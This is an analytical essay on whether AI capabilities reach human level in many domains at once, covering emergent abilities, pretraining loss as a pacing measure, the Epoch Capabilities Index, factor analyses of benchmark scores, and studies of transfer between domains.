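In 2022 and 2023, researchers argued about whether abilities appear suddenly as language models grow. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it but smaller ones don't, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. They collected many tasks on which performance was no better than chance until the models reached a certain size, and then improved quickly.

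*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) attributes most of these jumps to how the tests were scored. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and a model gets a mark only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right half the time scores about 3%. At 80% per digit it scores 33%, and at 95% it scores 77%, so steady progress on single digits looks like a jump in the final score. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, more than 92% of the supposedly emergent abilities appeared under two scoring methods, one of them this all-or-nothing kind.

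The dispute concerned the shape of each curve, whereas joint arrival depends on the dates.

All-or-nothing scores are also realistic for some jobs. Suppose a job has 50 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes the job 8% of the time. At 99% per step it finishes 61% of the time, and at 99.9% it finishes 95% of the time. If the same improvement made models more reliable at every kind of step, they could become useful at many long jobs within a short period. AI could also reach human level in many domains at about the same time this way, but only if reliability improved at similar rates in all of them.

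### Human text as a pull towards human level

Pretraining could bring AI to human level in all domains at once without an ability common to them all. People wrote most pretraining text, and a perfect predictor of that text would produce writing of about the same quality. Suppose 70% of the written answers to a certain medical question are right. A perfect predictor would assign right answers a total probability of 70%, so answers sampled from those probabilities would also be right 70% of the time. The same applies to cookery, tax law, and any other subject on which people have written enough.

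Imitation could supply the missing premise about thresholds. In the earlier example, a single rising ability reached the human ranges for bookkeeping, law and diplomacy at different times. A model that learns to imitate bookkeepers, lawyers and diplomats ends up within all three ranges, because human performance is the target in each. This holds however far apart the thresholds are, provided there is enough text about each domain. The amount needed will vary, since a model needs more text to learn skills that rarely help with prediction.

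Imitation works best for reaching an ordinary level of performance. Text by ordinary writers is plentiful and easy to collect, but the best people in a field write only a tiny part of what exists. A model that only reproduced what people write would also not get far past the best of them.

A model trained to predict human text could become somewhat more skilled than the typical writer of that text. In *Transcendence*, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a model on chess games between players rated no higher than 1,000. When it chose the moves to which it assigned the highest probability, it played at about 1,500, still far below a world champion's rating of about 2,800. Weak players make different mistakes, so the most common move in a position is often better than the move a typical player would choose. Choosing the most common answer fails where most people make the same mistake, and it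 doesn't help with unsolved mathematical problems.

Prediction can also reward more ability than any writer has, as Yudkowsky argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). A chemist who writes up an experiment only has to copy the results from an instrument, but a model has to know how the chemicals behave to predict those results exactly. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction*, found that people predicted text worse than even small language models. Language models therefore passed human level on their training task long before they could write a sound contract. Pretraining doesn't have to stop at human ability, but text helps a model reach that level much more directly than it helps the model exceed it.

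### Progress after the move to reinforcement learning

Some people argue that AI didn't race through the human range because it learned by imitation. Pretraining took a model from random weights to roughly human performance in a single run of a few months, and each advance since then has required new research. Critics reply that progress hasn't slowed. The length of the software tasks AI can complete has grown at least as fast since developers turned to reinforcement learning as it did when they were mainly scaling up pretraining. The two sides disagree partly because the first looks at how much a model improves during one training run, while the critics look at how much each new model improves on the last.

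The record critics cite isn't entirely smooth, but its bends show progress speeding up. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of notes begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that the best scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. OpenAI's models accounted for the change. Anthropic's models showed a similar bend only in late 2025, and nostalgebraist suspects that large-scale reinforcement learning caused both.

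Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports an acceleration on three of four measures at about the time reasoning models arrived. Developers were then also using more reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer, so the causes are hard to separate. The fourth measure, based on a machine learning test called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. That test gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions.

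Continued progress after 2024 doesn't refute the idea that imitation brought models to human level, because developers had by then added reinforcement learning as another source of improvement. But if reinforcement learning takes models beyond human level, it may take them further in some domains than in others, and WeirdML V2 is slight evidence of this.

### Whether pretraining loss measures general ability

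A defender of the pretraining argument would like a single measure of a model's general capability. In November 2026 Pachocki proposed perplexity as a shared measure for AI companies, and wrote that progress in training better predictors is key to understanding advances in AI. OpenAI has tracked perplexity privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's internal code, and models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at 0.68 to 0.70.

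These differences in loss correspond to small changes in prediction. At a loss of 0.99, the probability a model gives to the correct next token is 37% (geometric mean). At 0.76 it is 47%, and at 0.69 it is 50%. If the quantization model held for OpenAI's models, with the exponent from Pythia and no unpredictable part of the loss, the fall from 0.99 to 0.76 would mean about 25 times as many quanta. This very rough calculation fits the large difference in what the models can do, but it doesn't show which skills the new quanta were.

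Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that loss has held up remarkably well as a measure while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Improvements in loss have accompanied advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity. Those fields are all fairly close to code, so the correlation is weaker evidence that diplomacy or event planning would improve too.

Toby Ord's worry about the curve is that recent models train with more focus on code, which would especially improve their predictions of code. Ivanov tested this on 19 open reasoning models with between 8 billion and one trillion weights, using separate collections of web text, code and miscellaneous writing. Losses on the three collections were strongly correlated, and together with a model's release date, loss explained 90% of the variation in the Epoch Capabilities Index. The choice of collection made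 little difference. Losses on individual datasets were less consistently correlated.

This is good evidence that open models which predict one kind of text well tend to predict others well too. It is weaker evidence for a shared ability, because the quantization model predicts the same correlations without one. If larger models simply get further down the same list of separate skills, they will have lower losses on every kind of text, but they could still acquire the skills for law and diplomacy years apart.

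Loss also depends on how closely the training text resembles the test. Patel and Han (2026) varied the training data in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, the study of datasets and model designs mentioned earlier, so they decided they could not compare the models by their loss on one fixed dataset. They used ten relatively easy benchmarks instead, most of them multiple-choice. With 10^19 operations of training, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The models on OpenAI's curve also differ in their training data, so some of the fall in loss may reflect training text that more closely resembles OpenAI's code.

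Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found that OpenAI's losses have fallen seven times faster since February 2026. If that pace continued, the loss would go from 0.76 to 0.69, the middle of Pachocki's next range, in a little over five months. At the old pace it would take more than three years.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks the bend may show OpenAI catching up. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026, known as Spud, as the result of two years of research coming together. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied the improvements it had saved up, and used computing power that had become available in the meantime. The fast decline might then end once those improvements ran out. gw doesn't claim that this is definitely what happened, but considers it the explanation others have to beat.

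Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. His first objection to using it alone as a limit on AI development is that it misses the effect of reinforcement learning, which also counts against it as a measure of ability. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index.

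Comparing the OpenAI models discussed earlier helps to roughly separate the effects of pretraining and reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5, which had better pretraining but wasn't trained as a reasoning model, scored ten points higher than GPT-4o, while o3 scored 22 points higher with almost the same loss as GPT-4o. This suggests that better pretraining helped, but reinforcement learning helped more. These weren't controlled experiments, since the models also differed in other ways.

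Kaplan's second objection is that companies could easily make a model's loss suggest that it is weaker than it is. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, a change in training might raise the loss without weakening the model, with almost no drawback for the company. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme case in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never writes the letter Z gives zero probability to any token containing it, so its loss becomes infinite as soon as a Z appears in the test, but the model could still be extremely capable. They think auditors would catch such an obvious case, though subtler versions might be hard to distinguish from an ordinary change in method.

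Kaplan also notes that each company measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare the shapes of the curves but not their heights. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily make a shared test. A harder problem, which Pachocki acknowledges, is that nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach, because some of the code may be unpredictable. On OpenAI's code, the fall from 0.99 to 0.76 removed 59% of the removable loss if the lowest possible loss is 0.60, but 23% if it is zero.

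According to Faisal, Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound. A low loss would then guarantee a minimum level of ability, and post-training could add more. But the capability index in Kaplan's comparisons is an average over tests, so a model could meet the lower bound with very high scores in mathematics and programming and still be far below human level in a domain that the index hardly covers.

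## What benchmark scores show about a common ability in AI models

Language models that do well on one test usually do well on others, as one would expect if a common ability governed most skills. This is more direct evidence about AI than human test scores are, but other things could also make the models' scores rise together.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A single benchmark can compare only models of roughly similar ability. The first two GPT models would both score zero on FrontierMath, although the second was much better. OpenAI's o1 and o3 would probably both get nearly full marks on WinoGrande, an older test of working out what a sentence refers to. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) joins many benchmarks into one scale that covers weak and strong models alike. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the formula behind it:

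score of model *m* on benchmark *b* = σ(α_b·(C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x)

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is the slope, which is steeper when the benchmark's questions are similar in difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If the slope is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73%, and a model three units above it scores 95%.

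Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1. Model A scores 50% on the older one and 5% on the newer one, while model B scores 95% and 50%. B is 2.9 units more capable than A, and the newer benchmark is 2.9 units harder than the older one. Model C has a score only on the newer benchmark, 73%, which puts it one unit above B. The formula predicts that C would score 98% on the older benchmark.

With real data, a computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit the known scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. Epoch AI now sets them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

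The formula assumes that one number describes a model's capability, so a model's ECI can't be evidence that it has a single ability. Ho and colleagues say this assumption is false and that they made it for simplicity. The relevant evidence is how well one number fits the scores. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula accounted for an average of 81% of the variation, though the capabilities had been estimated from those same scores. Its errors also followed a pattern. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on a programming benchmark, as did Google's Gemini models on one that uses images.

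### One large component and one small one

A simpler check is whether different benchmarks rank models in the same order. Epoch AI compared every pair among 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. A model's rank on one benchmark therefore predicts its rank on a benchmark in another category nearly as well as its rank on one in the same category.

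Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of scores on all the benchmarks that varies most from model to model, then a second weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component captured about half of the variance. Every benchmark had a positive weight in it, and the weights were fairly similar. PhD-level science questions had a weight of 0.30, computer-aided design 0.24 and FrontierMath Tier 4 0.19.

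The second component was barely larger than expected from random data. Its weights were positive for tests of operating a computer and doing simulated office work, and negative for tests of understanding video and for FrontierMath Tier 4. The five models that scored highest on it were all Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI named it "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on models that write software and carry out tasks, and Epoch AI thinks the company gave Claude this profile on purpose.

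Claude's relative weakness in mathematics has since shrunk. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that Claude models were still better at software than their overall ECI would suggest, but that Opus 4.6 and 4.7 scored within one point of their overall ECI in mathematics. Claude Fable 5 then beat GPT-5.6 Sol on FrontierMath Tier 4, a test on which earlier Claude models had been relatively weak.

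### Factor analyses of language models

Several other studies found a larger general factor than Epoch AI did. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 open models and removed those that were too similar, which left 591. The average correlation among 12 tests was 0.73, well above the 0.45 to 0.50 typical of people. The data fitted a general factor plus one smaller factor for reading and knowledge. Ilić and Gignac had expected four separate abilities below the general one, for reasoning, mathematics, reading and subject knowledge, but the statistical model with those four failed.

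The tests explain part of the difference between models and people. Some have thousands of questions, and a model doesn't get tired, so chance affects its scores less than a person's. On the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63. The tests were also narrow. Nine of the 12 came from one collection of exam questions, and none measured spatial ability or short-term memory.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten popular benchmarks and also found one dominant factor. It attributes this partly to a fault in the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores for 84 leading models and found that two numbers per model could describe most of the variation.

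Two further studies examined what the general factor might be. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) tracked it across major models released between 2019 and 2025. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) compared it with model size in thousands of open models, using tasks such as detecting sarcasm and counting objects.

| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variance |
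|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% of what the tests share |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | 84 | 133 | over 90%, for two factors |

These percentages are not directly comparable, partly because a small set of tests makes the first component look larger. If every pair among K tests has the same correlation *r*, the first component's share is

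(1 + (K − 1)·r) / K

If every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.5, the first principal component explains 60% of the variance in scores with five tests and 51% with 40. With five unrelated tests, it would explain 20%. Krakauer's 90% is still impressive, since five tests need an average correlation of about 0.88 to reach it.

### Newer models and larger models

Models released years apart differ on almost everything, which inflates the correlations. If release date accounts for 60% of the variance in both chemistry and law scores, the two will have a correlation of 0.6 even if they have nothing else in common. Epoch AI gives a real example. METR's test of how long a task AI can complete covers models from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any other test would put models that far apart in the same order. Fiction.liveBench, a reading test, covers only models released since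 December 2024, so its ranking of models can more easily differ from those of other tests.

Krakauer measured how much release dates inflate the general factor. Release date accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variance in each of the five main tests. After Krakauer subtracted the trend over time, the average correlation between tests was still 0.71, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. Release dates therefore do not fully explain the general factor, because a model that is unusually good for its date at one thing tends to be unusually good for its date at others.

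Krakauer also argues that the general factor is weakening because companies have begun to specialise. Its share fell from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 77% among those released in the following six months. Each figure comes from only seven models, so one or two unusual models could account for the fall.

A second argument for specialisation is weaker still. When Krakauer removed the first component, most of the remaining correlations were negative, and their average was −0.24. Krakauer interprets this as evidence of trade-offs between skills. But the first component was close to a plain average of the five tests, and deviations from an average must add up to zero, so a model that is above its own average on one test has to be below it on another. With five equally variable tests, the average correlation would be −0.25 even if no skill came at another's expense.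 The two pairs of tests that stayed positively correlated are more informative. One pair was competition mathematics and PhD-level science, and the other was school arithmetic and short programs.

Model size has an effect similar to that of release date, since a model with 70 billion weights beats one with a billion at nearly everything. Adjusting for the number of weights lowered the average rank correlation between tasks in Kearns's data from 0.64 to 0.48. Kearns concludes that the general ability Ilić and Gignac reported is best explained as a stand-in for model size.

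Kearns's main evidence is that the dominant factor disappears in a better statistical model, which converts scores with a logistic curve like the one in the ECI and adds the number of weights. Instead of one factor with 72% of the shared variance, this model finds three, with 41%, 36% and 14%. But the conversion alone gives 41%, 37% and 14%, so the change of scale broke up the dominant factor, not the adjustment for size. The method also allows the factors to correlate, so finding three doesn't rule out a general ability that affects them all.

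Even if Kearns is right about size, that would not refute the pretraining argument. If scaling raises a common ability, that ability should closely follow size, so adjusting for size removes part of the effect. But the quantization model predicts the same pattern without a common ability, as it does for losses on different kinds of text.

Kearns's three factors are more relevant to whether domains reach human level together. All three rose with model size, but from different starting points. The first covered simple tasks such as counting objects and reading tables. The second, which included sarcasm and judgements about causes, began to rise in larger models. The third appeared mostly in the largest models and covered tasks with many steps, such as keeping track of objects that people swap repeatedly. Skills that improve with scale can therefore arrive at different times, at least in open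 models on multiple-choice tasks.

### Missing scores and the choice of tests

Nobody runs every model on every benchmark, so before its component analysis, Epoch AI filled in each missing score with an average of the scores of the five most similar models. If a model does well on the benchmarks it was run on, those similar models probably do too, so the estimated score will usually be high. The method therefore tends to fill gaps with values that fit the general pattern. But this cannot be the main reason for a general factor, because Ilić and Gignac, as well as Kearns, found a strong one in data without gaps.

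Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested their method by hiding known scores and predicting them. The predictions were typically within 4.6 percentage points of the hidden score. Scores on five well-chosen benchmarks predicted a model's other published scores with a typical error of about four points. When they predicted scores for 27 models using only five of each model's own scores and data from before its release, the typical error was 4.8 points. These tests are stronger evidence than a good fit to known scores, because the method had not used the scores it predicted.

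But it could predict only published scores. About 77% of the model-benchmark combinations in the data had no score, and the gaps were not random, since people mostly run popular models on popular benchmarks. If models are much worse at a rarely tested skill than we would expect from their other scores, a test on published scores may never reveal it.

The choice of benchmarks has the same bias. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet too easy. These criteria are sensible for tracking progress, but they favour the skills that developers are already trying to improve. Developers can also train for particular benchmarks, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that the makers of open models do this more than other developers. A high correlation between programming and mathematics scores may provide little evidence about event planning, which has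 no widely used test.

New benchmarks can also change what the index measures. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that adding many hard coding tests tilts the index towards coding, so a model that is especially good at coding appears to make a leap in general capability. The essay suggests that this explains some of the acceleration in the ECI in 2024, when reasoning models arrived alongside many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. These tests separate strong models from weak ones about one and a half times as sharply as older tests did. The essay calls this evidence far from conclusive.

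Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* warns against comparing the separate indices for mathematics and software to check whether the two domains are advancing together, because the method scales each index to match the general one. If both rise by ten points, that doesn't mean that AI improved equally at both.

### Why the index does not locate human level

As the example of bookkeeping, law and diplomacy showed, even perfectly correlated scores would not mean that AI reaches human level in different domains together. The ECI formula can express the problem in years. If people score *s* on a benchmark, a model matches them when its capability is

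C = D_b + ln(s / (1 − s)) / α_b

Suppose two benchmarks each have a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 1, so a model gets the same score on both. Professionals score 90% on the first and 30% on the second. AI matches them on the second benchmark at a capability of 1.2, but on the first only at 4.2. Ho and colleagues found that the best models were improving by about 0.55 units a year. At that rate, AI would match professionals on the second benchmark about five and a half years before it matched them on the first, even though a single ability determined its scores on both.

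The index's difficulty ratings come from AI results, so they don't show what people find hard. Placing people on the index requires human scores, and a single human position might not fit every test. The same essay on the index argues that people differ along one line and language models along another, and that the two lines match poorly. On this view, AI's abilities look uneven partly because we take human abilities as the standard. In the essay's example, a bat scientist marvels at human eyesight and finds our sonar atrocious.

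### Deep and contingent worlds

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large first component. In what it calls the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks. Developers can only raise that one ability, which improves the model at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and improving one doesn't help with another. Models still become good at many things because developers pay for each skill that customers want.

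The two worlds can produce the same scores. Suppose three companies spend $10 million, $20 million and $40 million on training. In the deep world, the money buys general ability, so the company that spends the most has the best model at both law and programming. In the contingent world, each company spends half its money on law and half on programming. The biggest spender still has the best model at both, and the smallest spender the worst. Scores in law and programming are perfectly correlated either way, because in the contingent world a bigger budget raises both scores, as a common ability would.

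The deep and contingent worlds predict different results only when a company spends unevenly across domains. If the biggest spender put everything into programming, its model would still be the best at law in the deep world but would have no legal skill in the contingent one. Epoch AI sees Claudiness as a weak example of uneven spending leading to uneven skill. Anthropic concentrated on programming and computer use, and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. Claude later improved at mathematics, but that doesn't show which world is the real one, since Anthropic may have paid for mathematics training directly, or skill from other training may have carried over.

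Developers also spend heavily on specialised training material, such as practice tasks for particular industries. Epoch AI considers this stronger evidence for the contingent world, because a company that could raise every skill at once would have less reason to buy material for each one. But companies might also buy this material because training on one industry's tasks improves a model's work in others.

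AlphaGo had a single skill, which fits the contingent world. The early rapid progress of language models looks more like the deep world. Training on fairly unselected web text was enough for them to beat systems that researchers had designed for particular language tasks, though nobody had trained them on those tasks one at a time.

A third possibility, suggested by the quantization model, is that the skills are separate, as in the contingent world, but a single large training run provides many of them. Developers would then get broad improvement by paying for one run, as in the deep world, but only in subjects the training text covers well. Benchmark scores would look much the same here too, since most benchmarks test things that people have written about at length.

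Epoch AI proposes testing models on an unusual task that they have not seen in training, to find out whether their scores follow the general component. They should in a deep world, but in a contingent world a model's rank on other tests would predict little about its rank on this one. Such a test is hard to choose because outsiders don't know what developers trained their models on. Tests that the best models fail also get more attention than tests they pass, so a collection of well-known unusual benchmarks would probably exaggerate how often general ability falls short.

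Progress could stay broad even in the contingent world. Epoch AI sees no limit in principle to training models on everything, as long as developers can keep paying for data and computing power. But the order in which AI reached human level in different domains would then depend heavily on what developers chose to pay for. AI might reach human level in law and programming in the same year because both have rich customers, but reach it in a small trade with few written records only once somebody found it worth the expense.

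## Whether skill learned in one domain carries over to others

A language model may pass a law exam through coverage, because its training text included many statutes, judgments and old exam papers, or through transfer, because it learned to reason well from other subjects. The balance between the two affects which domains will lag behind. If AI's skill comes almost entirely from coverage, it will stay weak in any trade that people have written little about. If transfer is strong, learning to reason better from mathematics and programming will improve its work in that trade too.

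### Telling coverage and transfer apart

An experiment can separate coverage from transfer by withholding a domain. Researchers train some models on text that includes law and others on the same text without it. They then train half of each group on something else, such as mathematics, and give every model the same law exam. The results might look like this invented example:

| | No mathematics training | Mathematics training |
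|---|---|---|
| **No legal text** | 30% | 32% |
| **Legal text** | 50% | 70% |

Training on legal text alone adds 20 points, which is the effect of coverage. Mathematics training adds only 2 points to a model trained without legal text, but 20 points to one trained with it. A researcher who tested only the models trained on legal text would find a lot of transfer, and might wrongly expect as much in a domain absent from the training data.

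Outsiders can't reliably tell whether a frontier model has carried skill from one domain to another, because they don't know what is in its pretraining data. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, partly blame this problem for the conflicting findings on whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new. If a model improves at chemistry after training on mathematics, it may have learned to reason about chemistry, or it may have become better at using chemistry it learned in pretraining. Researchers therefore either train small models on text they control or continue training an open model whose pretraining data they have to guess at.

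### How much data pretraining saves

In *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021), Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI made an early attempt to measure transfer. They trained some models only on Python code and others on English text first, then Python. For each model that started with English, they calculated how much extra Python a model of the same size would have needed to predict Python equally well without the English. They called this amount the effective data transferred.

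In one case, a model with 40 million weights read English and then 300,000 characters of Python. It did as well as a model that had read about a thousand times as much Python and no English. When Python was scarce, the results fitted a simple formula:

D_T = k·D_F^α·N^β

D_T is the effective data transferred, D_F is the amount of Python the model was trained on, and N is its number of weights. For transfer from English to Python, k was 19,000, α was 0.18 and β was 0.38. A model with ten times as many weights therefore gets 2.4 times as much effective data (10^0.38) from the same English text, which supports the idea that scaling up pretraining strengthens transfer. But a tenfold increase in effective data requires about 430 times as many weights.

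Hernandez and colleagues estimated by extrapolation that, for a model of GPT-3's size that had read almost no Python, training on English text would help as much as about 370 million characters of Python. That is a lot to get from another subject, but it is less than 2% of the 22 billion characters of Python they had collected. They found that adding code in other programming languages to the English text increased the benefit about tenfold, but that training on Python itself was still much better. Skill seems to transfer far more between closely related subjects than between distant ones.

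Pretraining could also do harm. When Python data was plentiful, small models pretrained on English ended up worse at predicting Python than models trained only on Python, as if the earlier training had made them harder to retrain. The study measured only prediction of Python and did not use reinforcement learning, so its formula may not hold for other subjects or for modern post-training. The English text may also have contained a little Python, in which case some of the apparent transfer came from training on Python directly.

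*An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) uses the term "transfer gap" for the most that pretraining could help with a particular task, even with unlimited data. In a domain where that limit is low, developers would eventually have to collect data from the domain itself, however large their models became. The limit could differ between domains, which would be a problem for the argument that pretraining brings AI to human level in all of them at once.

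### Models that had not read a subject

More recently, Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, withheld all of medicine from pretraining but kept biology. They were testing whether developers could keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, and used medicine as a harmless substitute. A classifier marked the medical words and passages in a large collection of educational web text, and the models were not trained to predict them. The models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights.

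The largest model predicted medical articles only as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. It scored around chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the American medical licensing exam, while its scores in biology and other subjects did not noticeably fall. It answered people's everyday health questions correctly a tenth as often as a model trained on all the text.

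This is strong evidence that coverage matters, because biology is about as close to medicine as any subject and still didn't make up for the missing medical text. Measured in compute, models trained without medical text also fell further behind ordinary models as they got larger. If general ability could replace coverage, that gap should have shrunk.

The figure of 7,000 exaggerates the effect on skill because it measures how well the models predicted medical articles, and these models had no practice in producing medical words. The exam results are a fairer measure of skill. But even the largest model was tiny by current standards and could barely reason, so it had little reasoning ability to carry over to another domain. Nobody has published the same experiment on a model that can solve research problems in mathematics.

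A small amount of training data on a domain can also produce results that look like transfer from other domains. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2's training documents were in English, yet the model picked up some basic French, apparently from French phrases quoted in those documents. *DETER* (2026), a later study that also removed medicine, set its filter to catch 99% of medical documents, because a model's predictions in a subject improve quickly if even a few relevant documents slip through. More than half of the documents the filter removed were not medical. Since the web contains at least a little about almost everything, models trained on it have probably been trained on something about most of the domains in which they seem to succeed by reasoning alone.

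One way to ensure that a model has not read about a subject is to train it only on text older than the subject. Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford trained a model, talkie, on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, according to Boing Boing's *Researchers built a language model that thinks it's still 1930* (2026). It has 13 billion weights. They also trained a modern model with the same design and amount of compute, which talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* describes as a control.

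*Introducing talkie* reports a test in which pairs of such models, one old and one modern, wrote short Python programs. Computers did not exist in 1930, so the old models could learn Python only from a few examples in their input. In one success, a model was given a program that encoded a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and it wrote the program that decodes the message. Its answer was nearly a copy of the original, with a plus sign changed to a minus.

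That is a real but modest case of transfer. People wrote about ciphers and about undoing a calculation long before 1931, so the model's training data included the idea, and the model only needed to express it in an unfamiliar notation. If a model trained on the same text could write a large program, that would be much stronger evidence that general ability can extend to domains the training data doesn't cover.

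### What training on mathematics does for other skills

Developers now train models heavily with reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming. If the skills models learn this way carry over, training in a few domains with good graders could raise ability in many others.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open models specialised for reasoning and found that most that did well in mathematics had not made similar gains in other domains. Models trained with reinforcement learning carried over more of their gains than models trained to imitate worked solutions. But the models also differed in size and training data, so Huan and colleagues ran a controlled comparison.

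They started with one pretrained model, Qwen3-14B-Base, and trained two copies on the same mathematical problems. One copy learned to imitate correct solutions by a stronger model. The other produced its own solutions, and reinforcement learning rewarded it when the final answer was right. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

| Test | Before | Reinforcement learning | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
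| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| PhD-level science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| Medical exam questions (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| Questions about a conversation (CoQA) | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics improved all of these scores, while imitation made several much worse. Both methods made models about equally good at competition mathematics, so how a model learns a skill affects whether the skill helps elsewhere. Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed the model less. It mostly affected words that organise an argument, such as "but" and "so", whereas imitation also affected many words unrelated to the problem.

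The size of the transfer varies a lot. Scores rose by 15 points in science but by less than three on medical questions, perhaps because the medical questions depend more on knowing facts. Huan and colleagues summarise such results by dividing the average proportional gain on other tests by the average proportional gain in mathematics. This ratio is about 80% for the four tests of reasoning outside mathematics, mostly because the score on the planning test rose sixfold from a very low start. Without that test, the ratio would be about 15%.

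A very low starting score can mean that a model doesn't answer in the form the test expects. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) trained a model to find counterexamples to mathematical statements and tested it on MATH-500, a standard problem set that was not part of this training. The score rose from 13% to 55% after imitation training and to 65% after reinforcement learning. Much of the first rise came from learning to present answers properly. The last ten points are a better estimate of transfer, and they came from reinforcement learning, as in Huan and colleagues' comparison.

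Transfer also occurs in much larger models. In *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot AI reports that reinforcement learning on tasks with images improved its model's scores on written tests of knowledge and PhD-level science. Moonshot had pretrained the model on images and text together, and says this linked the two. So the transfer was again between domains the model had already learned about.

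### Whether transfer depends on earlier reading

Studies that train models on several domains suggest that pretraining matters a great deal. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, collected problems with checkable answers in six domains: mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles, predicting what a program will do without running it, and answering questions from tables. For each domain, they used reinforcement learning to train a separate copy of Qwen2.5, an open model, on 3,000 problems.

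Models improved readily at mathematics, programming and science after reinforcement learning on some other domain, but improved little at logic, program prediction and tables unless they trained on them directly. Results were similar for models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights. Cheng and colleagues think this is because Qwen2.5 was pretrained on a lot of mathematics, code and science and much less of the rest. On this view, reinforcement learning on almost anything helps a model use skills it already has, but a less familiar domain requires new ones.

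They could not check this directly, because they hadn't controlled Qwen2.5's pretraining data. Difficulty could explain part of the pattern, since even in the familiar domains of mathematics and programming, training on other domains helped little with the hardest problems and more with ordinary ones. AI might reach the level of an average adult in many domains through transfer but need practice in each domain to match its experts.

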